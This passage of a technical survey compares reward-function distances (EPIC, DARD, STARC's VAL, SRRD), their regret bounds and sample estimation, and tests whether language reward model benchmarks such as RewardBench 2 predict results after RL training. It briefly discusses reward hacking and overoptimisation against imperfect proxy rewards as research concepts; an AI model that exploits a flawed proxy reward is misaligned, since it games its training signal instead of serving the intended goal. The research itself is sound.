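| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

Only the last row contains STARC distances. VAL's correlation with regret is 0.856, clearly higher than the 0.778 and 0.782 of the original versions of EPIC and DARD, which use L2. A linear fit on VAL would explain about 73% of the variance in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC. VAL also did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of rescaling and comparison.

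Much of the advantage seems to come from ignoring impossible transitions, which does not require a STARC distance. Switching from L2 to weighted L2 cuts the gap between EPIC and VAL from 0.078 to 0.033. DARD reached a correlation of 0.861 with L1 rescaling and a weighted L1 comparison, slightly above VAL with L2. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from the version of VAL that does not average over next states. This version does not remove S'-redistribution, so it lacks STARC's guarantees. The difference between 0.876 and 0.873 is too small to matter, but this version's high correlation shows that a distance can correlate well with regret in these environments without being sound and complete.

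Skalse and colleagues also note that eight of the ten best measures use VAL. These eight amount to two distinct distances, each counted four times. VAL gives the same canonical reward for every next state, so weighting by transition probability changes only the overall scale.

### What the test leaves out

The experimenters computed each distance and the matching regret in the same environment. This is the right test for STARC, but EPIC is mainly meant to compare rewards when the dynamics may change. To test EPIC for that use, one would compute the distance once and then measure regret under altered dynamics. The PointMaze experiment did this, and EPIC separated two good learned rewards from two bad ones.

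The test also measures regret only for optimal policies, although the paper's introduction describes the results as correlations with worst-case regret. These two kinds of regret can differ a lot, as they did for the two proxies in the earlier three-action example. The test therefore provides no direct evidence on how closely any distance tracks the regret in STARC's theorems.

Using random rewards instead of learned ones could bias the results in either direction. Each step from one random reward to the other changes the values on possible and impossible transitions by the same fraction of the total difference. Agreement on impossible transitions is therefore a fair indication of agreement on possible ones, which helps EPIC. Learned rewards lack this link because their values on impossible transitions are extrapolated from the training data, so EPIC might do worse on them.

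Distance and regret both tend to increase along the path from one reward to the other, which raises the correlation for any reasonable distance measure. The 49,152 comparisons come from only 3,072 paths, so they are far from independent. Choosing between several decent proxies is also harder than telling a slightly altered reward from an unrelated one.

Some of the random rewards were also unlike anything a designer would use. The experimenters made a fifth of them sparse by setting every entry below 3 to zero. The entries came from a standard normal distribution, so only about five or six of the 4,096 stayed nonzero, and on average fewer than one of those applied to a possible transition.

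There is little evidence from larger environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances for four hand-made rewards in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. They found that the distances increased in the expected order, from a shaped copy of the true reward to its negative, but they did not train policies on these rewards or measure regret.

### Weaker criteria than worst-case regret

Worst-case regret may be stricter than a user needs. The proxy that ranks A, C, B has a worst-case regret of 0.99 even though its best policy is the right one. In a 2025 blog post, Joar Skalse qualified the paper's conclusion, writing that STARC captures similarity under at least one informative definition. The best definition depends on the use. In a thesis from the same year, Skalse points out that a reward inferred for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real preferences as long as it helps the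 imitator, but a reward meant to describe those preferences should match them as closely as possible.

One way to relax the criterion is to fix the policy from which training starts. Suppose the true returns of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, and their proxy returns are 10, 0 and 9. The largest loss in true return from a change that does not lower the proxy return is zero if the policy starts at A, 63% of the range if it starts from a random choice among the three states, and 90% if it starts at B. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking uses a similar comparison with a reference policy. The relaxed criterion protects against training that makes a policy worse, but a proxy that never improves the policy can also satisfy it.

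Another option is to require only that the proxy's optimal policy be good. Newer distances still take this approach. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduces SRRD, a distance for cases with few sampled transitions, and, like EPIC, bounds only the regret of optimal policies.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) shows why the weaker requirement can be the only realistic one. An observer tries to infer the reward function of a learner who is still finding out which actions are best. The learner's average regret per step tends to zero, but the observer sees only the actions and not the rewards. In a problem with a single state, the observer can predict a reward for the learner's previous action and none for any other. If the learner's total regret after T steps is at most f(T), then following these predictions gives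 a total regret of at most 1 + f(T). For example, if the learner's total regret over 10,000 steps is at most 100, the total regret from following the predictions is at most 101.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can give a comparable guarantee for the largest reward error. For any method, there is a learner for which the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. A learner who has found the best action can stop trying the others, so their behaviour need not reveal how good the others are. The guarantee for optimal actions is therefore fragile when the environment changes. For example, if the learner's favourite action becomes unavailable, the observer's predicted reward does not indicate which of the remaining actions to choose.

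A third approach compares how two rewards rank a set of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses such a score, called TAC, because training policies takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable in the environments it studies. Another reason the paper gives is that a trained policy tests only the trajectories that the proxy ranks highest, which would be true even if training took little compute. In the example with A, B and C, the proxy gets only two of the three pairwise comparisons right, so a ranking score would detect the error that optimal-policy regret misses.

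However, a ranking doesn't show the size of each difference. Swapping A and B would lose one unit of true return and swapping B and C would lose nine, but each swap reverses one comparison. The result also depends on which trajectories are in the set, and shaping can change the result if those trajectories start in different states.

None of these criteria removes the need for good coverage. Lee and colleagues prove this for optimal-policy regret in single-step problems where the learner has a fixed dataset and the candidate reward functions do not include the true one. For every learning method, there is some true reward for which the regret is at least of order √(Cε), where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a coverage coefficient of 100, this lower bound is 0.1, up to a constant factor. More data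 from the same distribution does not reduce it.

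## Estimating a reward distance from samples

In the small environments where Skalse and colleagues compared distances, a computer can list all 4,096 rewards and compute each distance exactly. Learned rewards are usually neural networks with continuous inputs, so one has to estimate the distance between them from a sample of transitions. The estimate depends on which reward values one can obtain and trust. A hand-written reward function returns the intended value for any transition. A network also returns a value for any transition, but that value is unreliable if the transition is unlike the training data. A log of recorded rewards contains values only for the transitions in it.

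### How EPIC's estimate uses impossible transitions

To estimate EPIC's canonical reward, draw M random pairs of a state xᵢ and an action uᵢ. For each state s in the data, the estimated average reward for leaving s is

ĝ(s) = (1/M) Σᵢ R(s, uᵢ, xᵢ),

and the estimated canonical reward is

R(s, a, s') + γĝ(s') − ĝ(s) − (γ/M) Σⱼ ĝ(xⱼ).

The distance is calculated from the correlation between the two rewards' canonical values over a batch of N transitions. The last term of the canonical value is the same for every transition, so it does not affect the correlation.

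R(s, uᵢ, xᵢ) can include impossible transitions because xᵢ can be any state in the data, even one that action uᵢ cannot lead to from s. On a ten-by-ten grid where each action leads to one neighbouring cell, 99 of the 100 cells are impossible next states for a given s and uᵢ. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a transition for which a network's reward output would be unreliable.

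A larger M does not help, because it only brings ĝ(s) closer to the average of the network's predictions. If these predictions are wrong by e(s) on average, the canonical reward changes by γe(s') − e(s), apart from a constant. This is a shaping term, so it cannot change which policy is best, but EPIC counts it as a difference between the rewards.

The same paper demonstrates the problem with an artificial reward that equals a shaped copy of the true reward on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.642, the same as the plain Pearson distance, which uses no canonicalisation. The noise averages to almost zero in ĝ, so canonicalisation removed none of the shaping.

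### DARD

DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) replaces most of the random jumps with steps that a model of the environment predicts. Its transformed reward is

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where A is a random action, S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is a state that can follow s'. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

The last term pairs S' with a state that follows s', rather than one that follows S', so that shaping cancels. A shaping potential Φ adds γ²Φ(S'') to the first term in the brackets, and the last term has to end in the same S'' to cancel it. This cancellation works even if the model of the environment is wrong.

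Some of the queried transitions are still impossible, though they stay close to real steps. Suppose an agent on a line moves from cell 5 to cell 6. Cell 5 can be followed by 4 or 6, and cell 6 by 5 or 7. The last term therefore includes impossible transitions such as a jump from 4 to 7, or a move from 4 to 5 with the action "left". EPIC might instead use the reward for a jump from 6 to 90.

The experiments used a grid of 64 actions in Bouncing Balls and 16 in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The number of reward evaluations grows with the square of the number of actions, so 100,000 transitions in Bouncing Balls require about 410 million evaluations, fewer than EPIC needed with its usual settings. But a full grid would be impractical for a robot with six action dimensions, because eight values per dimension would give 262,144 actions.

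### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

The experimenters learned three rewards in each environment, all from a shaped version of the true reward or from its returns. They learned one by regression on recorded transitions and another from preferences between short trajectories. They learned the third by regression on shuffled data, with random actions and next states, to match the transitions on which EPIC evaluates a reward. The table gives each learned reward's distances from the true reward, measured on transitions from a random policy, and the true return of policies trained on it. All figures are averages over five repetitions of the whole process.

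| Reward | Balls, DARD | Balls, EPIC | Balls, return | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

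In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trained good policies, but EPIC placed it almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be. Shuffling the training data reduced the distance to 0.014, which suggests that the impossible transitions caused the large distance. The test was designed to be difficult for EPIC, since one of the network's inputs was a squared distance between the two states, which becomes huge for a random jump.

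In Reacher, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the preference reward than for the regression reward, though policies trained on the preference reward earned far less. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC did not distinguish the two. DARD ranked them correctly, with a difference of nearly five standard errors.

However, the two DARD distances differ only slightly. Distances of 0.050 and 0.064 correspond to correlations of 0.995 and 0.992, and a reader would not predict from the second that training on this reward would lose 60% of the return. In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward was almost twice as far from the true reward, at 0.110, yet policies trained on it did better than those trained on the true reward. A DARD distance that is harmless in one environment may therefore accompany a large loss of return in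 another.

A larger test in Reacher used 128 rewards with random weights on the distance to the goal, the size of the action and a bonus for reaching the goal. Small DARD distances generally went with high returns. Much of this came from the sign of the goal bonus, because policies trained with a negative bonus learned to stay away from the goal. Some rewards with small distances still gave low returns because they were so sparse that the optimiser had not finished training the policy, a problem that distances between rewards cannot detect.

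The experimenters also replaced the simulator with a learned model of the environment. The distances hardly changed, except in Reacher with data from an expert policy, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The learned model overestimated the arm's movements, which put it clearly out of range of the goal, where rewards are easier to predict. Model errors can therefore hide disagreement between rewards. The paper's example is a driving model that never predicts collisions. If the data contain none either, two rewards that differ only on collisions may look identical.

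### Where DARD fails

DARD subtracts the average reward of nearby transitions, so it works badly when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards. Suppose rewards vary by 1 across a maze but only by 0.01 among the steps available from any one place, and a network's errors are also about 0.01. The distance between the true reward and the network's estimate is about 0.005 across the whole maze. After DARD subtracts the local average, the remaining differences in reward are only as large as the errors, and the distance rises to about 0.38.

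The experimenters found this in PointMaze, where the agent must steer around a wall. With random coverage, a regression reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making each time step five times as long increased the differences between neighbouring states and reduced these distances to 0.016 and 0.006. For the same reason, the experimenters had lengthened the time step in Reacher and added the goal bonus before running the main test, so the Reacher results come from an environment adapted to suit DARD.

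PointMaze was also a favourable case for EPIC. The true reward there does not depend on the next state, so learned networks tend not to depend on it either, and impossible jumps do little harm. This may explain part of EPIC's success in the tests by Gleave and colleagues.

Skalse and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. Unlike EPIC's canonical reward, DARD's transformed reward is generally not a shaped version of the original, because its last term depends on s and s' together. It may therefore rank policies differently from the original.

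An example shows that no such bound can hold if the data contain only possible transitions. An agent chooses once between two absorbing states, U and V, with γ = 0.8. The true reward is 1 for entering U, −1 for entering V and 0 for everything else. The proxy gives −1 for entering U, 1 for entering V and 0 for staying. It also gives 5 for the impossible jump from U to V and −5 for the impossible jump from V to U.

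For the step into U, DARD's last term averages the proxy's rewards for staying in U and for jumping from V to U, which gives −2.5. The transformed proxy reward is therefore −1 − 0.8 × (−2.5) = 1, the same as the transformed true reward. By the same calculation, both transformed rewards are −1 for the step into V. The DARD distance is therefore zero, even though the proxy's best policy is the worst one under the true reward. A learned network is unlikely to extrapolate in exactly this way, so the example casts more doubt on DARD as a guarantee than as an estimate.

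### Logs with missing rewards

Sometimes there is no reward function to query, only a log of transitions and their rewards. The log then lacks most of the rewards that EPIC's estimate requires. If M is 100 and the log contains only four of the required transitions, the estimator still divides the sum of their rewards by 100, so it removes only about 4% of the shaping.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* measures this effect with eight states and a reward that is constant apart from random shaping, so its canonical value should always be zero. When the log contained every transition, the estimate was exact. When about a third were missing, the estimate's standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 2.84, and when 77% were missing, it was 7.36.

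The paper's own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), uses only averages that a log is likely to contain. Its canonical reward is

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains those that follow s. S₃ contains every starting state in the log, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages correspond to those in EPIC, and the other four cancel the shaping that remains. Only the last two averages pair states with successors of other states. Some of the required transitions should still be in the log, because S₁ is part of S₄ and S₂ is part of S₃.

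The theoretical argument for SRRD is weaker than it looks. It bounds the leftover shaping, relative to the size of the reward, by M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is now the largest potential and Z the largest reward. But the leftover shaping can reach 2M for all three. The bounds differ only because the proof divides by the number of terms left in each formula when data are missing, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. The paper acknowledges that the order of the bounds may not hold in practice.

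The experiments are better evidence. The first compared logs from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. On a 20-by-20 grid and a similar version of Bouncing Balls, SRRD approached zero with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the logs covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did barely better than a comparison with no canonicalisation. This test only checks whether a measure wrongly reports a difference between equivalent rewards, so a measure that always returned zero would pass.

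The second experiment rules out such a measure, because the task was to distinguish agents using the distances between their rewards. The experimenters computed rewards from the behaviour of different agents, then identified the agent behind each new reward from its nearest neighbours. They tested 28 combinations of seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, and four kinds of reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its average advantage over EPIC was 3.8 percentage points.

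Neither experiment measures regret. Two agents may be easy to distinguish by habits that don't reduce their reward, or may behave almost identically except for one disastrous action. SRRD has a regret bound for optimal policies, but there is still no evidence that it predicts actual regret better than EPIC does.

### Learning a value function for each reward

VAL, the STARC canonicalisation that replaces rewards with advantages, avoids impossible transitions completely, but it requires an estimate of a fixed policy's value function. In a large environment, this means choosing a policy, such as acting at random, and training a separate network for each reward function to predict the policy's returns.

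Skalse and colleagues estimated reward distances from samples for four hand-made rewards in Reacher. The distances run from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | not known |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 if unrelated |
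| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The first distance should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it is larger because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. This does not explain why the distance for the negative reward is too small. Independent errors in the value networks are a more likely cause, because they weaken every correlation and so pull every distance towards 1.41. If 40% of the variance in each canonical reward were noise, equivalent rewards would appear 0.89 apart and opposite rewards 1.79 apart, both close to the estimates.

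They add that the noise is not a fundamental problem for only ranking rewards, which is true for rewards as different as these four. But with 40% noise, two good proxies at exact distances of 0.1 and 0.3 would have estimated distances of 0.90 and 0.92, and a little additional error would reverse their order.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* also describes relying on value functions as somewhat contradictory. Direct comparison is supposed to avoid training policies, but value functions also need repeated updates and can take about as much computation as training a policy.

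The method Skalse and colleagues describe keeps the policy fixed, so it requires no optimisation or exploration. In a finite environment, one can find the policy's value function by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. In a larger environment, the same trajectories can be used for every reward function, because the policy does not depend on the reward. One can also test a value network on returns held out from training, whereas it is hard to tell whether a trained policy is close to optimal. If random actions would be dangerous, as in a hospital, the fixed policy can be the one that produced the existing records.

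This answers the objection that VAL brings back the confusion between a bad reward and a bad optimiser. The objection about compute remains, and the Reacher result shows that the extra compute does not guarantee an accurate distance.

### Comparing rewards without the true one

When the true reward is unavailable, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* suggests using a trusted substitute. Experts label the rewards in a small set of demonstrations, and developers train a network on these labels. They then compare rewards learned from larger, cheaper datasets against this network.

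If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, the triangle inequality guarantees the order of two candidates only when their measured distances differ by more than 2ε. Even a stand-in whose canonical reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true one is at an EPIC distance of 0.07, so the measured distances must differ by more than 0.14. Candidates at 0.10 and 0.20 could therefore be in the wrong order.

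The paper also proposes using the last deployed reward as the stand-in when developers retrain a reward on new data. A small distance supports deploying the new version, and a large one is a reason to inspect the transitions where the two rewards disagree. But ten updates of 0.05 each can move a reward by up to 0.5 in total, so the first trusted version is worth keeping for comparison too.

Even without a stand-in for the true reward, we can measure the distances between several learned rewards. If two of them are 0.3 apart, at least one must be 0.15 or more from the true reward. Small distances are much weaker evidence of accuracy, since rewards in a cluster may share a mistake. The nearest-neighbour experiment worked because rewards computed from the same agent's behaviour resemble each other. Three reward models trained on the same preference data may form a cluster for a similar reason,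 so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### A procedure for measuring and reporting distances

1. Choose the distance according to the environment and the rewards. VAL is the best founded if the environment is fixed and one can sample from it. EPIC suits hand-written rewards and environments that may change. DARD suits networks in a known environment where neighbouring rewards differ, and SRRD suits logs with many gaps. Use the discount factor from policy training, because canonicalisation with a different one leaves some shaping behind.

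2. Collect transitions from several policies, including a random one, the current one, the best one available and mixtures that switch between them during an episode. Add a few policies trained briefly on the proxy itself, since they seek out transitions that the proxy overvalues. This gives up some of the saving in compute. Calculate the distance for each source separately as well as for all of them together, because a flaw like Mirage's may show up in only one.

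3. Measure the noise before comparing candidates. Estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it, and between two independent estimates of the same canonical reward. Both should be zero. The distance between a reward and its negative should be the maximum. If a shaped copy comes out at 0.90, as in Reacher, small differences between candidates mean nothing.

4. Estimate the sampling error. Use the same transitions for every candidate, and resample whole trajectories, because neighbouring transitions are too similar to count as independent. Double N and M to see whether the distances move. To judge a learning method instead of one finished reward, repeat the data collection and learning too. If the reward is sparse, check that the sample contains some non-zero rewards, since a correlation with a constant is undefined. No confidence interval accounts for rare transitions that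 every sample missed.

5. For neural networks, compute both EPIC and DARD if a model of the environment is available. A large EPIC distance with a small DARD distance suggests that the disagreement comes mostly from impossible transitions. It matters only if the environment might change so that they become possible.

6. Report the distance for each source of transitions with its interval, the noise level from step 3, the sample sizes, the discount factor and the distance of a random reward for scale. Give correlations too, since the square root in the distance magnifies small disagreements. If possible, train policies on one near and one distant reward to show how much return a given distance costs in that environment.

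## Whether language reward model scores predict results after training

Developers use learned reward models mostly to train language models, and in that setting they seldom compute distances between them. They compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of preference examples in which a reward model gives its highest score to the preferred response. How well accuracy predicts the result depends a good deal on how they then use the reward model.

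### Training a policy or picking the best response

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label saying which one people preferred. The standard method assumes that response y₁ beats y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(y₂) − r(y₁)))

and looks for scores r that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. A lead of 1 point then means a 73% chance of being preferred.

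Best-of-N selection picks among N of the policy's responses, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy. A common method, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each score the average score of the others. It then makes responses with a positive difference more likely. RLOO treats the whole response as one action with one reward, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the bandit view.

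Best-of-N optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than training does. Best-of-16 can only select a response that appears among its 16 draws, so it makes no response more than 16 times as likely as before, and the coverage ratio is at most 16. By the root-mean-square bound, selecting with the proxy instead of the true reward loses at most eight times the proxy's root-mean-square error on the policy's own responses. Training can raise the ratio much further, to as much as about 22,000 in the earlier example with a KL penalty.

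### Centring scores within each prompt

Laidlaw and colleagues model this kind of training as a one-step problem with γ = 0, where the shaping term reduces to −Φ(s), which depends only on the prompt. The total shaping is the same when each token is treated as a separate action, if there is no discounting and the potential is zero after the last token. The shaping terms along a response then telescope to minus the potential of the prompt.

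If a reward model adds the same number to its score for every response to a prompt, RLOO's subtraction cancels that number exactly, and comparisons between those responses can't reveal it. The model's scores can therefore shift arbitrarily from one prompt to the next, and a comparison of reward models that doesn't remove these shifts will partly measure noise.

Centring the scores within each prompt, as Lee and colleagues did, removes these shifts:

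c(r)(x, y) = r(x, y) − average of r(x, ·) over the policy's responses to x.

This is VAL with γ = 0. EPIC's canonicalisation gives the same formula if its action distribution is the policy's own distribution of responses to each prompt, so the dispute between EPIC and STARC over impossible transitions does not arise. We then divide each reward function's centred scores by their root mean square over all prompts and responses. As in EPIC, the distance is √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of normalised scores.

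In the following example, the policy gives each of the two responses half of the time.

| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, better response | 8 | 7 |
| Easy prompt, worse response | 7 | 8 |
| Hard prompt, better response | 3 | 2 |
| Hard prompt, worse response | 2 | 3 |

The plain correlation between the two columns is 0.92 because both rewards are higher for the easy prompt. After centring, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, which is correct for a proxy that always prefers the worse response.

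The normalisation has to use one divisor for all prompts. Suppose a proxy ranks every pair correctly but triples the gap between the two responses on half the prompts. The policy that maximises the proxy still maximises the true reward, but the distance is 0.23. A nonzero distance is reasonable for a measure of worst-case regret, because a policy that improves on the exaggerated prompts and gets worse on the others can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. Someone who cares only about the optimal policy could divide separately for each prompt, as GRPO does.

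A language model gives every possible response some positive probability, so the version with one divisor is a STARC distance and is therefore sound and complete. But this guarantee has little practical value because its constants depend on the least likely responses, and a long response can easily have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Two sampled responses per prompt are enough to estimate the distance, because their centred scores are plus and minus half the difference between the two raw scores. In a multi-turn conversation, however, a response affects what the user asks next, so centring each prompt separately no longer removes all shaping.

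### The missing test of EPIC and STARC

There seems to be no published test of EPIC or STARC on reward models that score a language model's responses, though one may exist. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues encouraged researchers to report EPIC distances alongside training results. Shang and colleagues discuss this line of work but do not compute the distances. They object that these distances ignore how policy gradient responds to each error.

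The closest test is in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes EPIC distances for rewards from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a description. Those rewards depend only on the state reached, so the distance again reduces to a correlation. The test uses images of a simulated environment, so it is weak evidence about models that score text.

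The available data may partly explain the use of ranking accuracy instead of distances. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distances when a dataset contains true rewards, but preference datasets usually record only which response won, and ranking accuracy can be computed from that alone.

### RewardBench 2

Earlier work had already raised doubts about accuracy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the score given by a stronger reward model. In 2024, Wen and colleagues asked whether accuracy benchmarks predict later performance, and Frick and colleagues checked their own benchmark against models trained with reinforcement learning. Also in 2024, Ivison and colleagues found that reward models with quite different accuracies did about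 equally well when used in training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests it both ways. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of these, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, and also checks that the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that reward models have trained on them.

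The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tasks. For each prompt, the experimenters drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters, and used each reward model to select one. They had considered drawing responses from stronger models, but those gave so many correct answers that the choice of reward model mattered less. The 0.87 therefore comes from a setting where selection could improve results substantially.

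Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO, a policy-gradient method. Training started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models scored between about 50 and 69 on the benchmark, and their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tasks, so accuracy hardly mattered within that range. The next table gives correlations with the benchmark score, calculated from the results the paper lists for each reward model.

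| Reward models included | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without three trained on data with flipped preferences | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine described above | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The experimenters deliberately made the three flipped models bad, and one of them scored 6.1, far below random guessing. Without these three models, the correlation for PPO changes sign. The benchmark is useful for detecting broken reward models, but a developer choosing among decent ones would have done worse by picking the one with the highest score.

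### Shared lineage

The sign changes because of five reward models that scored 66 to 73 on the benchmark but produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 58.5. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from the Tulu model but were trained on a different preference dataset, Skywork, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO run. The cleanest comparison uses reward models trained with the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The first row averages two of these models.

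| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.6 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Changing only the starting model raised the benchmark score by ten points and slightly improved best-of-16, but it cut the PPO gain from 5.8 points to 2.3. The PPO gain shrank even though both starting models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

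This is good advice, but the evidence for it is limited because all the mismatched results come from one policy. The effect is hard to see in the later experiment by Shang and colleagues, where a reward model built on Qwen3-1.7B gave only the sixth-best result out of 13 for a policy from the same Qwen3-1.7B family. The best result came from a reward model built on Llama.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models score responses slightly higher when they come from the model the reward model was built on. The benchmark mixes responses from 20 models, so a reward model can gain or lose accuracy by scoring one model's style higher than another's. In training, every response comes from the same policy, and centring the rewards removes any bonus that all the responses share.

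### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues tried to repair accuracy by forgiving errors on responses whose proxy reward is below the policy's average, which their theory treats as mostly benign. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples for which

max r̂(x, y⁻) < max { r̂(x, y⁺), V(x) }.

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, the maximum on the left is over the rejected responses y⁻, and V(x) is the average proxy reward of ten responses from the policy before training. Plain accuracy is the same formula without V(x), so the harm-aware version is never lower.

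Suppose the proxy gives the preferred response 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, while the policy's own responses average 0.9. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both responses less likely. If the preferred response was the best one available, though, the policy loses its chance to learn it. A proxy could even have a harm-aware accuracy of 100% without the policy learning anything, if it gave 1 to everything the policy already tends to write and 0 to everything else.

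They trained four small language models with RLOO, using each of 13 reward models three times. A further reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the truth. It labelled the preferences and also measured how much each policy improved. They report the rank correlation between accuracy and improvement, along with a regret,

100 × (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best,

where R_best is the largest improvement that any of the 13 reward models produced and R_chosen is the improvement from the one with the highest accuracy. This is the loss from picking the wrong reward model. It differs from realised regret because it would be zero if all 13 were equally bad.

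Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than plain accuracy, but no correlation in the main experiment reached 0.4, and some were negative. The next table gives values calculated from the reported accuracies and improvements.

| Language model | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, plain | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
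| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The whole gain comes from the two Llama models. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no instruction training, the two kinds of accuracy are almost identical, presumably because its own responses scored so low that V(x) rarely made a difference. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be above about 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so none of these values is clearly different from zero.

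The regret figures are even more fragile. The same reward model had the highest plain accuracy for all four policies, but a different one had the highest harm-aware accuracy for three of them. On harm-aware accuracy, this other reward model led the first by four, two and one of the 500 prompts. It was the best of the 13 reward models for both Llama policies and the third worst for OLMo.

A single accuracy figure doesn't capture how a reward model's effect varies between policies. For example, internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, which put it in the middle of the 13 reward models. It gave OLMo the largest improvement of all 13, but it made Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's in only 0.9% of cases. Its harm-aware accuracy was about 85% for both policies.

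### Smaller tests from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. The rank correlation between reward models' accuracy on this benchmark and later results was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older benchmarks of the same kind. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that only six reward models were ranked. If so, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

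In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study reward models that write out reasons before they judge. They measure how many of a human expert's reasons the model also finds. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini found far fewer of the reasons. The researchers then trained two reward models, one rewarded only for correct choices and the other for correct reasons as well, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the first reward model had a win rate of 62.0% in creative writing, compared with 69.1% for the policy trained with the second.

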